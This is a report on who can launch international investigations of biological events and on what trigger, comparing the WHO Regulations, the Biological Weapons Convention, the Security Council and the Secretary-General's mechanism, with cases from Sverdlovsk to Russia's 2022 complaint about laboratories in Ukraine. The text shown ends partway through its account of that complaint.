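# Who can launch an international investigation of a biological event, and on what trigger

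## What a triggering rule settles, and who investigates biological events

Local health authorities do most investigations of biological events, and other countries usually accept their findings. But when the government that controls the site is itself under suspicion, blames a neighbour, or has no laboratory able to identify the cause, other countries may believe only an international inquiry. Whether one begins depends on a *triggering rule*, which settles who may request an investigation, what evidence they need, who decides, whether the country concerned must agree, and how fast the process moves.

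Four triggering rules matter for biological events, meaning any outbreak or release of disease in people, animals or plants, whatever its cause. The World Health Organization (WHO), the Biological Weapons Convention, the United Nations (UN) Security Council and the UN Secretary-General each have one. Diplomats wrote them decades apart, for different purposes, and they fit together badly.

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped through an exhaust vent at a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk, where someone had removed a clogged filter and not replaced it. Soviet reports recorded 96 cases and 66 deaths. Officials blamed contaminated meat and refused to let independent scientists investigate, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026). President Boris Yeltsin admitted the accident thirteen years later, by which time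 the KGB had reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

### Natural, accidental and deliberate events

*Converging and emerging threats to health security* defines a natural epidemic as one that arises without human intervention. People can also cause an epidemic by accident, as when a laboratory leaks or a vaccine maker fails to kill the virus in its product, or deliberately, by releasing a pathogen to do harm. Public health agencies assume by default that an outbreak is natural and do not routinely test whether it is. Attacks have been extremely rare, so the assumption is usually a good guess. Accidents are less rare. Dhawan and colleagues count 70 reported laboratory leaks between 1901 and 2024, 56 of which caused cases in the wider community.

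Identifying the pathogen may not show whether an event was deliberate. Investigators learn a good deal from finding sarin, a man-made nerve agent, at the site of an explosion. But *Investigation of Alleged Use of Biological Weapons* (Jakob, Kloth and Mergler, 2024) points out that bacteria, viruses and biological toxins occur in nature, so finding one is compatible with an attack, an accident or an ordinary outbreak. The choice of germ is also a poor guide. According to *Natural outbreaks and bioterrorism*, the Rajneesh sect in the United States used a quite common *Salmonella* in its attacks, while Ebola, a much more obvious candidate for a weapon, has caused large natural epidemics.

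Genetic evidence can mislead in both directions. Signs of engineering in a genome could come from a leak at a laboratory doing legitimate research, and a natural-looking genome does not rule out a laboratory origin, because repeatedly passing a pathogen through animals leaves markers that look natural. In some cases, though, genetic evidence is informative. The H1N1 influenza virus that reappeared in 1977 closely resembled strains from 1949 and 1950, suggesting that it had been stored frozen since then. But Chinese and Soviet virologists rejected the idea of a laboratory escape, and it gained wide acceptance only in 2009–2010.

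So investigators look for patterns. *Assessing Readiness of International Investigations into Alleged Biological Weapons Use* (Brackmann, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2025) lists several that point towards a deliberate release: first cases that are far apart but involve nearly identical germs, unusually high lethality, or a pathogen that is unusual for the place or season. A suspicious setting can also count, though it is weak evidence by itself. In 2023, Legionnaires' disease broke out in a Polish city that served as a hub for military aid to Ukraine, and rumours of sabotage followed. Local investigators established a natural origin, as others had done for an Ebola outbreak in Uganda that prompted similar rumours.

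Dhawan and colleagues found between 13 and 19 indicators of an accident in each of seven well-studied outbreaks. But they chose outbreaks that earlier researchers had already attributed to laboratories or vaccines, and identified the indicators in hindsight, so the counts cannot show how often a natural outbreak would have as many. They offer the list as a way to generate hypotheses and say it does not establish origin.

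The patients, samples, laboratory logs and witnesses that could distinguish one kind of event from another are mostly in the *host state*, the country where investigators would work. A triggering rule that requires proof of an attack before investigators may travel therefore requires evidence they can probably get only by going there.

### What each authority may look into

WHO deals with health risks under the International Health Regulations, which are binding rules on reporting, verifying and responding to health events that may cross borders. The Regulations cover disease "irrespective of origin or source", as worded in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). Their purpose does not include finding a culprit, and their definition of a health measure excludes law enforcement and security measures. They also do not cover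 a crop blight that does not harm people, because they define disease by its harm to humans.

The Biological Weapons Convention deals with breaches of its ban on developing, producing and holding biological weapons. It has been in force since 1975 and has 189 parties according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). A natural outbreak does not breach the ban, and on the face of it neither does a leak from a laboratory doing permitted work. The Convention has no inspectorate, so parties that suspect a breach can either consult one another or take an *Article VI complaint* to the Security Council.

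The Security Council deals with threats to peace and has the widest remit of all. Chapter VI of the UN Charter, which covers the peaceful settlement of disputes, lets the Council investigate any dispute, or any situation that might lead to international friction. The Council's remit can include natural outbreaks. In 2014 it declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security. Its voting rule limits what it can do, above all through the veto, which lets any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) block a decision on anything other than procedure.

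The Secretary-General deals with alleged attacks. The 1925 Geneva Protocol bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but contains no procedure for investigating a suspected violation. In 1987 the General Assembly therefore created the *Secretary-General's mechanism*, which lets the Secretary-General investigate alleged use of chemical, biological or toxin weapons without first asking the Security Council. UNODA's *Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons* describes it as the only international mechanism for investigating alleged use of biological weapons. It covers only use, not secret stockpiles or accidents. No Secretary-General has yet activated it for a biological case.

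### The five parts of a triggering rule

A triggering rule settles who may request an investigation, a point that is easy to overlook. Any UN member state may report a suspected attack to the Secretary-General or bring a dangerous situation to the Security Council. Only a party to the Convention may lodge an Article VI complaint. A hospital, university or company has no right to trigger any of these procedures, however good its data, and must first persuade a government to act. WHO may take account of reports from any source, but it responds by querying the host state and offering help.

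The evidence required varies a good deal. Article VI, in the treaty text attached to South Africa's *Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction Act, 1993*, says a complaint should include "all possible evidence confirming its validity". A report to the Secretary-General needs supporting information, and UNODA's *Updated Appendices to the UNSGM Guidelines & Procedures* give an outbreak of a non-endemic disease as an example of what might raise suspicion. This requirement is much lower, and more realistic for a government that has sick people but no access to the suspected source.

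The decision to investigate then falls to one official in the Secretary-General's mechanism, to fifteen governments in the Security Council, and in effect to the host state at WHO, since an on-site visit happens only if that state requests one or accepts an offer. All of them have some *political discretion*, meaning the freedom to start an investigation or not, whatever the facts reported, but the amount differs. Under the guidelines in the United Nations' *Chemical and Bacteriological (Biological) Weapons* (1989), the Secretary-General is expected to start an on-site investigation once the information warrants one, except in extraordinary circumstances. The Council is under no comparable expectation and may turn down a strong case for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

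*Host consent*, the host state's agreement to let investigators in, is different from a general duty to cooperate, though the two are easily confused. The same 1989 guidelines say that member states "should" grant rapid access, but their drafters offered them as recommendations, and Jakob and colleagues say bluntly that a team cannot investigate without the host's cooperation. On paper, the Security Council could order a state to admit inspectors, because under Article 25 of the UN Charter every member agrees to accept and carry out the Council's decisions.

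Deadlines matter more in investigating biological events than in most diplomacy because patients recover or die and samples degrade. The Secretary-General should decide whether to investigate within 24 hours of receiving a report and send a team within 48 hours of that decision, in both cases "if possible". When WHO asks a state to verify a report, the state must give an initial reply within 24 hours, but it has no deadline for admitting a team. The Convention's timetable is much slower. According to Zanders (2022), in *Treaties are like Roses*, its parties have up to 60 days from a request to convene a formal consultative meeting, and that meeting, held in Geneva, does not itself put investigators at the site. The Charter sets no deadline for the Council.

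A triggering rule governs how an inquiry starts. It does not cover how the team then works (which samples it takes, whom it interviews, which laboratories do the analysis) or the naming of a culprit. *Methods used in microbial forensics and epidemiological investigations for stronger health systems* explains that epidemiologists trace a microbe and its routes of spread on the assumption that the disease is natural, and that only a forensic inquiry goes on to attribution, or establishing who caused the outbreak. Attribution can also be separate politically. During the Iran–Iraq war, UN experts confirmed that chemical weapons had been used against Iran, and Western governments and the Security Council, among others, later publicly blamed Iraq.

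The rules differ in whether a state must accuse anyone at the outset. A state reporting to the Secretary-General may name a possible perpetrator if that is "possible and/or desirable", but does not have to. A state complaining under Article VI must first find that another party is in breach, so its complaint begins with an accusation. This makes Article VI poorly suited to a government that is worried but does not know what happened.

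### Events that nobody calls an attack

That government has no good option elsewhere either. *Risky Business*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes a gap between WHO, which is strong on natural outbreaks, and the Secretary-General's mechanism, which needs an allegation of deliberate use. The gap includes outbreaks of unclear origin that nobody has alleged to be attacks. NTI has proposed a new body, the Joint Assessment Mechanism, to fill it.

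No authority can examine an outbreak's origin unless someone makes an accusation, the host country invites it or the great powers agree. WHO's mission to China on the origins of COVID-19, for instance, depended on China's agreement. Some authorities do have jurisdiction, since WHO's Regulations apply whatever the origin and the Security Council may look into almost anything.

The Sverdlovsk outbreak would probably escape international investigation again under today's rules. WHO could ask Moscow to verify the reports and offer help, but Moscow could again blame contaminated meat and decline the offer. A party to the Convention could complain to the Security Council, where Moscow has a veto. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes under Chapter VI, but whether that rule would apply here is open to argument. The Secretary-General's mechanism would not cover the accident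 as we now understand it, because a leak from a weapons plant is not the use of a weapon. A government could invoke the mechanism by alleging an attack, but it would then be making a far more serious charge than it believed.

It is hard to say how often such cases arise. Honeyman, Gurdasani and colleagues (2025), in *Global Epidemiology of Outbreaks of Unknown Cause Identified by Open-Source Intelligence, 2020–2022*, searched news reports and other public sources for human and animal outbreaks whose cause was unknown at the time. They found 310 in three years and could find a later explanation for only 14%. The share was 40% in high-income countries and 11% in poorer ones, which suggests that many outbreaks go unexplained because laboratories are weak. They followed each outbreak for only three months, and norovirus was the most common explanation found for human outbreaks, so little can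 be inferred from these figures about hidden leaks or attacks. An authority that sent a team to every unexplained outbreak would be sending about two a week, often with little to go on. For 43% of the human outbreaks, the reports gave too little detail even to classify the illness. Any rule meant to close the gap therefore needs a further test of which outbreaks deserve a visit.

Side by side, the existing rules look like this:

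| Authority | Who may ask | Evidence needed | Who decides | Host consent | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | Host state; WHO may offer | Signs of a possible international emergency | Host state, in effect | Required | 24 hours for first reply; none for a visit |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Any party | "All possible evidence" for a complaint | Security Council, on a complaint | No access powers of its own | 60 days to convene a meeting; none for a complaint |
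| Security Council | Any UN member | No fixed standard | Nine votes and no veto | Not needed if the decision is binding | None |
| Secretary-General's mechanism | Any UN member | Credible supporting information | Secretary-General | Needed in practice | 24 hours to decide, 48 to send a team, if possible |

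## Investigation at a state's request: the UN Secretary-General's mechanism

An investigation under the UN Secretary-General's mechanism begins when a government reports a suspected attack to the Secretary-General, whom other governments have already asked to look into such reports. The reporting government need not be the victim. The Security Council does not vote, so no permanent member can veto the investigation.

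Governments might turn to the mechanism for different reasons. Jakob and colleagues mention a state that thinks an enemy has attacked it, a state that wants to clear itself of a charge, and an outside state that suspects a government of using these weapons in a civil war. A government may also lack the means to find out what happened, or want outsiders to confirm what its own investigators found.

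### How the General Assembly created the authority

The mechanism grew out of US accusations during the Cold War that Lao and Vietnamese forces had used chemical and toxin weapons in South-East Asia, and that the Soviet Union had used chemical weapons in Afghanistan. In 1980 the General Assembly, in resolution 35/144C, asked for an impartial investigation of these accusations with the help of medical and technical experts. The resolution passed by 78 votes to 17, with 36 abstentions, and the Soviet Union and its allies voted against it.

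The 1980 resolution covered only those allegations. Two years later, in resolution 37/98D, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to investigate information from any member state about a possible breach of the Geneva Protocol or of customary international law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding. It also asked him to keep lists of experts and laboratories and to devise procedures. The resolution passed by 86 votes to 19 with 33 abstentions, and the Soviet bloc again voted no. A group of consultants finished the procedures in 1984.

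By then Iran was reporting Iraqi chemical attacks, and Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar ordered several investigations between 1984 and 1988. Both superpowers opposed him at first. As Jakob and colleagues recount, drawing on work by Jez Littlewood, the Soviet Union apparently thought he was intruding on the Security Council's right to decide when and where to investigate. The United States hoped Iraq would prevail and was willing to overlook its conduct. He went ahead anyway, and his experts confirmed repeated attacks. Public pressure grew, and in November 1987 the Assembly adopted resolution 42/37C without a vote.

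The mechanism still rests on that resolution, in which the Assembly "requests" the Secretary-General to investigate reports from any member state, establish the facts and report promptly to all members. The Security Council followed in 1988 with resolution 620, which used the weaker verb "encourages", according to *Mechanisms Available to States Parties to Investigate the Alleged Use* (2004), a background paper by the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) Secretariat for the convention's parties. The Council's support helped politically, but the Secretary-General already had his authority from the Assembly.

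The Assembly had also asked for detailed guidelines. Six experts from Bulgaria, Egypt, France, the Soviet Union, Sweden and the United States wrote them. The group, which included a Soviet general and an American arms control official, approved the text unanimously in August 1989. The Assembly endorsed it without a vote in resolution 45/57C in December 1990. In the covering report that the United Nations published with the guidelines, however, Pérez de Cuéllar noted that the recommendations were the experts' own and that he could not judge all of their technical content.

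### From report to dispatch

Paragraphs 25 to 27 of the guidelines cover the report that starts the process. The reporting state should supply supporting information, and Appendix I, which a group of experts revised in 2007, lists what would help. The version UNODA publishes has fifteen headings. The state should describe what made it suspicious, with dates and a timeline, and give the location (with GPS coordinates), the weather and the suspected means of spread, such as aerial bombs, insects or drinking water. It should also report the number of victims, their symptoms and how they responded to treatment, any effects on animals and crops, and any samples it has taken. If it is also the host state, it should say what transport, refrigeration, interpreters and medical support it can offer the team.

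All of this applies only "as far as possible", so a report with little detail is still valid. This matters for biological events because several headings, such as the number of weapons and the area they affected, suit an attack that somebody saw or heard. After a covert release of a germ, a government may know only that people are ill. The 2007 revisers recognised this problem, noting elsewhere in the appendices that a biological event may have begun days or weeks before anyone asks for an investigation.

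The Secretary-General assesses whether the information is sufficient, conclusive and credible (paragraphs 28 to 31). He can do this alone or with *expert consultants*, senior specialists who advise him on legal, scientific, military and logistical questions. He appoints them from among candidates proposed by governments. If the report is unclear, he should ask the reporting state to clarify it, and the state should answer within 24 to 36 hours. He may also use information from any other member state, so a government with good satellites or laboratories can strengthen a weaker neighbour's case.

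Paragraph 32 sets a 24-hour deadline for a decision, but the clarifications alone may take 36 hours. In its summary of the procedure, the BWC Secretariat counts the 24 hours from the *final* submission of the report. This resolves the conflict, but it also means the 24 hours do not start until the clarifications are finished.

Once the Secretary-General has decided to investigate, he should immediately start arranging access and assembling a team, so that it can leave within the 48 hours allowed. Under paragraphs 89 to 93, he picks a core team, appoints its members directly and alerts the laboratories that may have to test samples. He also asks the host state to preserve the site, keep samples from patients and the dead, locate hospitalized casualties and identify witnesses. Even if the team is late, these requests may save evidence that would otherwise disappear.

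The team may well arrive late. Under a planning appendix added in the 2007 revision, experts should assess the mission's risks and write plans for sampling, interviews, logistics and command. Team members also need visas, fitted protective equipment and sometimes extra training. Political and security problems can cause much longer delays than these preparations, as in 2013, when five months passed between the activation of the mechanism for Syria and the dispatch of a team.

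### How much choice the Secretary-General has

Article 98 of the UN Charter obliges the Secretary-General, as the UN's chief official, to perform the functions that the Assembly entrusts to him. A request from the Assembly therefore binds him more tightly than it would bind a government, even though the Assembly's "requests" and the experts' "should" do not sound like orders. It would be hard for him to announce that he no longer investigates such reports.

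The word "should" is looser. The experts discussed how to make an on-site investigation obligatory under defined conditions, but settled for recommendations. Their wording is not wholly consistent. Under paragraph 32, the Secretary-General "should" investigate on site whenever the information warrants it, while under paragraph 81 he "may decide" to launch an investigation, keeping in mind the Security Council's resolutions.

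Paragraph 33 is more informative, because it sets out when he may decline to send a team:

- **Doubtful evidence.** The reporting state's clarifications have not settled the uncertainties, and he concludes, after consulting experts, that further investigation is not warranted.
- **Technical obstacles.** Too much time has passed, for example, for anyone to establish the facts objectively.
- **No safe access.** The information does warrant an investigation, but he cannot get the team safely to the site.

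Once the Secretary-General accepts that a case is good, only a lack of safe access excuses him from sending a team. Even then, he should find out whether a neighbouring country holds useful evidence and would admit the team. If that fails too, he should evaluate whatever the reporting state sent, acknowledge that nobody could verify it, and watch for a later chance to visit. Doubtful evidence and technical obstacles matter earlier, as reasons to find that the case is not good enough. He therefore has a great deal of freedom in deciding whether a case is strong, but little freedom to refuse it once he decides that it is.

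The Secretary-General also has to explain himself least when he declines because the evidence is doubtful, which is the ground that gives him the most freedom. He then needs to inform only the state that reported, whereas if he declines because of technical obstacles or lack of access, he should inform all member states and include an evaluation of the report. A Secretary-General who wanted to avoid a quarrel with a powerful government could therefore find the evidence ambiguous and say so in private. The main check on him is that the reporting state could publish his reasons or report again with better evidence.

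The Secretary-General's independence in practice is harder to judge. Jakob and colleagues think he would probably consult members of the Security Council before acting, as past Secretaries-General have done, though nothing obliges him to. He also has a personal reason to listen to the permanent members, since any of them can veto his reappointment. But Pérez de Cuéllar investigated Iraq's attacks when neither superpower wanted him to. That is good evidence that a determined Secretary-General can use the authority, though it comes from only one Secretary-General, nearly forty years ago.

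The Secretary-General's discretion does not extend to starting an investigation on his own initiative. The 1987 request covers reports from member states, so on its wording he cannot use the mechanism in response to a newspaper story or a WHO alert, however alarming, until a member state reports to him.

### Who has asked, and what investigators found

Secretaries-General have carried out six investigations or series of investigations since 1981, by the count of Jakob and colleagues:

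| Years | Countries involved | Who asked | Allegation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–82 | Laos, Vietnam, Cambodia | United States | Chemical and toxin weapons ("yellow rain") | Inconclusive |
| 1981–82 | Afghanistan | United States | Chemical and toxin weapons | Inconclusive |
| 1984–88 | Iran, Iraq | Iran | Iraqi chemical attacks on Iran | Use confirmed in Iran and Iraq |
| 1992 | Mozambique | Mozambique | Chemical attack by rebels | Inconclusive |
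| 1992 | Azerbaijan | Armenia | Armenian use of chemical weapons, which Armenia wanted to refute | No evidence of use |
| 2013 | Syria | Syria, France, United Kingdom, United States | Chemical attacks in the civil war | Use confirmed in four cases, inconclusive in three |

The investigations for Iran are the mechanism's clearest success. They were also the only ones to continue for years, with repeated missions during a war. Iraq eventually admitted using chemical weapons, though the admission concerned its 1988 attack on its own Kurdish citizens at Halabja.

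The government of Mozambique accused RENAMO, the rebel movement it was fighting, of a chemical attack, but the investigators could not confirm that one had taken place. The case shows that a government can use the mechanism against an armed group on its own territory, and that an investigation can be inconclusive even with the host government's consent.

In the Azerbaijan case, the accused state requested the investigation. Azerbaijan had accused Armenia of using chemical weapons against it, and Armenia asked the Secretary-General to investigate. His team found no evidence of chemical weapons. That does not prove that none were used, but Armenia could now cite outside experts instead of its own denial. An accused state can make such a request because the triggering rule requires only a report of possible use, and the state that makes the report need not believe it.

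A state falsely accused of a biological attack could also ask the Secretary-General to investigate in order to clear its name. This would help less against other kinds of accusation, because the mechanism covers only the alleged use of weapons. In 2022, for example, Russia accused Ukraine and the United States of weapons-related biological activities on Ukrainian territory, and neither could readily have used the mechanism to clear its name.

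Investigators confirmed an attack in two of the six cases, and in both the country under attack had itself asked for the investigation, alone or with others. When the United States asked for investigations of events in other countries, none of the accused governments cooperated and the investigators never reached the sites. Six cases are too few to establish much of a pattern.

The list is also short. Only three of the six investigations began after the Assembly set up the permanent mechanism in 1987, and two decades passed between the second and third of those three. Many more chemical investigations are unlikely, because the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 and now with 193 parties, has its own inspectors at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), who would normally take the lead. That leaves mostly biological cases for the Secretary-General.

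### Why there has been no biological case

The simplest explanation for the gap is that biological attacks hardly ever happen, and this probably accounts for most of it. Jakob and colleagues name only a few countries that others currently suspect of running a biological weapons programme. Iraq used chemical weapons openly and repeatedly in a major war, but no state has done anything similar with biological weapons since the mechanism began.

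The mechanism responds to allegations, which are more common than attacks. In 1997 Cuba accused the United States of spreading a plant pest over Cuban territory. The mechanism exists to investigate such allegations of use, but Cuba instead called for consultations under the Biological Weapons Convention, which reached no definite conclusion. Cuba's reason for this choice is unclear. One possible attraction of consultations is that the accuser takes part in them, whereas independent experts may report that the accusation is wrong. A government that knows its charge is weak or false has good reason to avoid the Secretary-General's mechanism.

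Governments with honest suspicions may never become confident enough to report them. A doctor who sees dozens of people choking after an air raid can reasonably suspect a chemical attack the same day, but a cluster of pneumonia cases looks at first like natural disease. By the time anyone notices that the strain or the pattern of cases is odd, the government may have lost much of the evidence it would want to report. This problem is worst for countries with few laboratories, which would also benefit most from outside help.

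The mechanism may also work as a deterrent. UNODA officials have told governments that it discourages states from developing or using biological weapons, but the record would be just as empty if nobody had wanted to attack.

A Secretary-General may also have quietly turned down a request. Jakob and colleagues mention no such refusal, but one could have stayed private, because he is allowed to decline on grounds of doubtful evidence and tell only the state concerned. I would not put much weight on this, given that Secretaries-General have investigated chemical allegations under heavy pressure. Rarity and ambiguous evidence are better explanations, and Cuba's choice shows that some accusers prefer a forum that won't check their claims.

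### The roster in 2026

The mechanism has no standing inspectorate, so the Secretary-General would draw his team from a confidential roster of people and laboratories that governments have nominated. In July 2026 the roster listed 649 qualified experts, 139 expert consultants and 102 laboratories, according to UNODA's newsletter *The Secretary-General’s Mechanism* (2026).

Far fewer people have been trained than are on the roster. The basic course lasts two weeks, and just under a hundred people had taken it by late 2023, according to UNODA, which has run four more courses since. The one in Johannesburg in July 2026 had 16 participants. At that size, the four courses would bring the total to perhaps 160, or about a quarter of the present roster even if none of them has left. Voluntary contributions pay for this work, and Canada is a frequent donor. In 2023 the responsible team had four posts,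 one of them part-time.

The closest the mechanism has come to a real biological case is a simulated investigation of a biological attack, which Germany hosted in 2022. Jakob and colleagues take the exercise as evidence that the mechanism works, although it also revealed a need for more people skilled in interviewing, communication and media analysis. An exercise can test sampling and teamwork, but not whether the Secretary-General would approve a weakly documented request against a powerful state, or how quickly.

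### The dispute over revising the guidelines

Russia has tried since 2020 to have the guidelines revised. It submitted draft resolutions to the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament, in three successive years, and lost each time:

| Year | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 31 | 67 | 63 |
| 2021 | 31 | 64 | 77 |
| 2022 | 30 | 65 | 77 |

The 2020 draft called for a review of the guidelines, but it also stated that governments should deal with allegations of biological weapons use only within the framework of the Biological Weapons Convention. In effect, states would have had to complain to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto, and could no longer have taken a biological allegation straight to the Secretary-General. Iran voted for the draft as a whole but against the paragraph on the Council's role, because it thought Western countries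 dominated the Council.

Russia dropped mention of the Council from the 2021 and 2022 drafts and asked only for a review. But in those years it also proposed to the Convention's parties that government experts write separate rules for Article VI investigations, which would again have involved the Council.

Since then Russia has relied on joint statements. In October 2025 it joined China, Iran and fourteen other states in the *Joint Statement In Support of the Efforts to Strengthen the United Nations* (2025). On 20 October 2026 its foreign ministry published a new one, with Algeria as the eighteenth signatory. Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026), a Russian state media report, quotes the new statement's central demand that the Secretary-General "organize a review of the existing rules and procedures".

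The signatories argue that science has advanced since 1990, that new threats such as chemical and biological terrorism have appeared, and that the guidelines have not been updated except for some of the appendices in 2007. They also point out in the 2025 statement that, under paragraph 103 of the guidelines, the Secretary-General should periodically review the text with his expert consultants, considering changes that member states propose, and submit revisions to the Assembly if it asks for them.

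These arguments are reasonable, and the founding documents support them more than the signatories claim. In resolution 42/37C the Assembly recognised that it would need to review the arrangements for chemical investigations once a chemical weapons convention came into force. The convention came into force in 1997, but the guidelines still describe it as a future event. The UN has since made a separate cooperation agreement with the OPCW, so the outdated wording may do little practical harm.

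China is a signatory but still takes part in the mechanism. It has nominated experts and laboratories to the roster and led laboratory proficiency tests in 2022 and 2024, according to 闫 (2026), in *中俄等18国发表联合声明*, a report for the Chinese news site Huanqiu. It also supports discussing improvements to the rules.

Opponents of the earlier drafts included the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union's members. Some argued that only the Secretary-General has the authority to start a revision. Others said the guidelines work as they are, and some accused Russia of trying to undermine trust in the mechanism. Jakob and colleagues largely agree with the opponents, noting that the guidelines are general enough to fit many situations, that investigators applied them successfully in Syria, and that the 2007 revision had already added material on biological investigations.

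The objection about authority is now weak, because the recent statements ask the Secretary-General to conduct the review himself, on the model of 2007. The objection about motive is stronger. The government calling for technical updates proposed in 2020 to send every biological allegation to the Security Council, where it holds a veto, so it cannot expect other states to take its interest in those updates at face value.

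Resolution 42/37C protects the mechanism's independence by giving any member state the right to report and the Secretary-General a mandate to investigate without a Security Council vote. Experts revising the guidelines could not remove either. They could, however, change the standard of evidence, the deadlines and the grounds for declining, which largely determine how much discretion the Secretary-General has. For example, a rule that a report must include laboratory confirmation would look like a scientific improvement but would exclude most of the countries likely to need help.

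A limited review by the Secretary-General's own consultants therefore seems fairly safe, and could fix faults such as the conflicting deadlines. The risk would rise if the revised text went to the Assembly, where governments could bargain over every line. Russia has never come close to a majority there, but its opponents have not had one either. In 2022, abstentions outnumbered the votes on each side, and it is hard to predict how the abstainers would vote on a text presented in the Secretary-General's name. The 18 states addressed their request to António Guterres, who leaves office on 31 December 2026, so his successor will probably make the decision.

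## Complaint and vote: the Biological Weapons Convention and the Security Council

The Secretary-General may send investigators only when a member state reports an alleged attack. A government that suspects another of secretly developing or stockpiling biological weapons has to use the Biological Weapons Convention instead. The convention entitles it to complain to the Security Council, which votes on whether to investigate.

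A government that suspects another of violating the Convention can use two procedures. Under Article V, it can call the other parties to a meeting and question the country it suspects. Under Article VI, it can complain to the Security Council. In more than fifty years, governments have called two formal meetings and lodged one complaint, none of which led to an investigation.

### Consultation under Article V

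Article V commits the parties to consult one another and cooperate in solving any problems with the Convention's objective or application. The treaty does not set out a procedure, but the parties later agreed on one at the review conferences they hold about every five years. Any party may request a *formal consultative meeting*, which all the others can attend and the accused state cannot block. *The Past, Present and Future of BWC Article V Consultations*, published by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes the timetable that the parties added in 1991, with an informal meeting on procedure at 30 days and the formal meeting within 60. Participating states share the cost in proportion to their UN dues.

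As UNIDIR notes, the parties can in principle use this meeting to request specialised assistance without risking a veto in the Security Council. The BWC Secretariat thought that action under Article V could even lead to an investigation by the Secretary-General, but neither of the two meetings led to one.

Cuba called the first in August 1997, accusing the United States of spreading the insect *Thrips palmi*, a plant pest. Russia called the second in June 2022, over biological laboratories in Ukraine that the United States had helped fund.

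According to *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation* (Zanders, 2023), Russia had run a low-level disinformation campaign about such laboratories for about a decade and escalated it after invading Ukraine in February 2022. It then produced documents that it said came from captured Ukrainian laboratories. In March its ambassador told the Security Council that the Pentagon was supervising at least 30 laboratories in Ukraine, where scientists were trying to make plague, anthrax and cholera more dangerous. In June Russia sent lists of questions to the United States and Ukraine. The United States replied in August that these were mostly assertions and misreadings of documents. By then Russia had asked for the formal meeting.

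Eighty-nine parties attended the meeting, from 5 to 9 September 2022, and Ukraine and the United States answered the charges at length. Seven states, among them China, Cuba and Syria, signed a joint statement with Russia. A larger group, most of it Western, dismissed the charges as fabricated. The Trench's *Russia’s apoplexy over biological research*, an analysis on a website about chemical and biological disarmament, counts an overwhelming majority of the participants as rejecting Russia's case. That is probably too generous to the United States, because another group, almost as large as the Western one and including Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, made cautious statements that did not clearly take either side. The chair's final report recorded no consensus.

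The meeting could hardly have ended with a finding. The Trench points out that the accuser and the accused both take part in building the consensus, so either can prevent one. The United States was never going to join a finding that it had broken the Convention, and Russia was never going to join one that cleared the United States. Cuba and the United States had been in the same position in 1997. Even a meeting with conclusive proof would have ended without a finding, unless the accused state confessed.

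The Trench does not think leaving out the two adversaries would work, and suggests that the parties decide by a large majority instead. This would produce an outcome, but The Trench concedes that a collective judgement by governments is not a statement of fact. Nobody at a consultative meeting inspects a laboratory or tests a sample. Letting the same majority call in outside experts might be more useful. But the parties would have to adopt either change by consensus, and any state that expects to be accused one day has a reason to object.

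The 2022 meeting still had some value because it made the accused governments answer in public and gave other governments a record they could use. Eight weeks later, several members of the Security Council relied on that record to explain why they would not support an investigation.

### Complaint under Article VI

Only a party to the Convention may lodge an Article VI complaint, which should include "all possible evidence" for the charge and a request that the Security Council consider the complaint. The quoted phrase calls for all the evidence the complainant has but sets no level of proof, and the parties have never agreed on one.

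Each party promises in the second paragraph of Article VI to cooperate in "any investigation which the Security Council may initiate". The words "may initiate" give the Council full political discretion, so it can hold a debate without opening an investigation. The duty to cooperate binds all parties, including the accused state, but begins only if the Council decides to investigate.

The parties tried to strengthen this procedure in 1991. According to the BWC Secretariat, their review conference that year invited the Security Council to consider any complaint immediately and to start whatever measures it thought necessary. The parties could do little more than invite the Council to act, because the parties to a treaty cannot give it orders.

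They also left open how an investigation would work. Adedeji Ebo, a senior UN disarmament official, told the Council in October 2022 that the Convention gives no guidance on this and that the parties had never developed any. The 1991 conference had recalled the resolution in which the Council encouraged the Secretary-General to investigate alleged use, and in 2004 the BWC Secretariat inferred from this that the Council could refer an Article VI complaint to him. He has guidelines and a roster of experts, but a referral would help only with alleged attacks, which a government can report to him directly. For a suspected secret programme, where Article VI matters most, the Council would have to design the investigation from scratch.

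### The Council's own power

The Council can investigate without a complaint. Article 34 of the UN Charter lets it investigate disputes and sources of friction to find out whether they are likely to endanger peace. It can do this even if no state has broken a treaty and no threat to peace exists yet. The Council could use Article 34 for a suspicious outbreak in a country outside the Convention, or for a laboratory leak that had caused a dispute between two neighbouring countries.

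An Article VI complaint therefore adds little to the Council's legal powers. It brings the parties' promise to cooperate and a strong claim to a hearing. A hearing is fairly easy to get, because the Council generally treats its agenda as a procedural matter, which nine of its 15 members can decide and none can veto.

Opening an investigation is harder. Lawyers now generally class it as a decision of substance, which requires nine votes in favour and no vote against from a permanent member. An abstention by a permanent member does not block the decision, but it does not count towards the nine either, so a proposal to investigate can fail without a veto if too few members support it.

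Article 34 belongs to Chapter VI of the Charter, on the peaceful settlement of disputes. The Council has also set up inquiries under Chapter VII, which covers threats to peace and lets it impose binding measures, as it did with weapons inspections in Iraq. The Council often does not name the chapter it is using, and that omission matters a good deal for the veto.

### Russia's complaint of October 2022

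On 24 October 2022, Russia became the first state to lodge an Article VI complaint. Its 309-page letter included the material it had already shown at press conferences and earlier Council meetings. Russia attached a draft resolution that would set up a commission to investigate the United States and Ukraine.

The commission would have consisted of all 15 members of the Council, so Russia, the accuser, and the United States, one of the accused, would both have taken part in the investigation. Ukraine, also accused and home to the laboratories, would have had no seat. The commission was to report by 30 November, in time for the Convention's next review conference. The draft did not settle who would chair it or how it would work.

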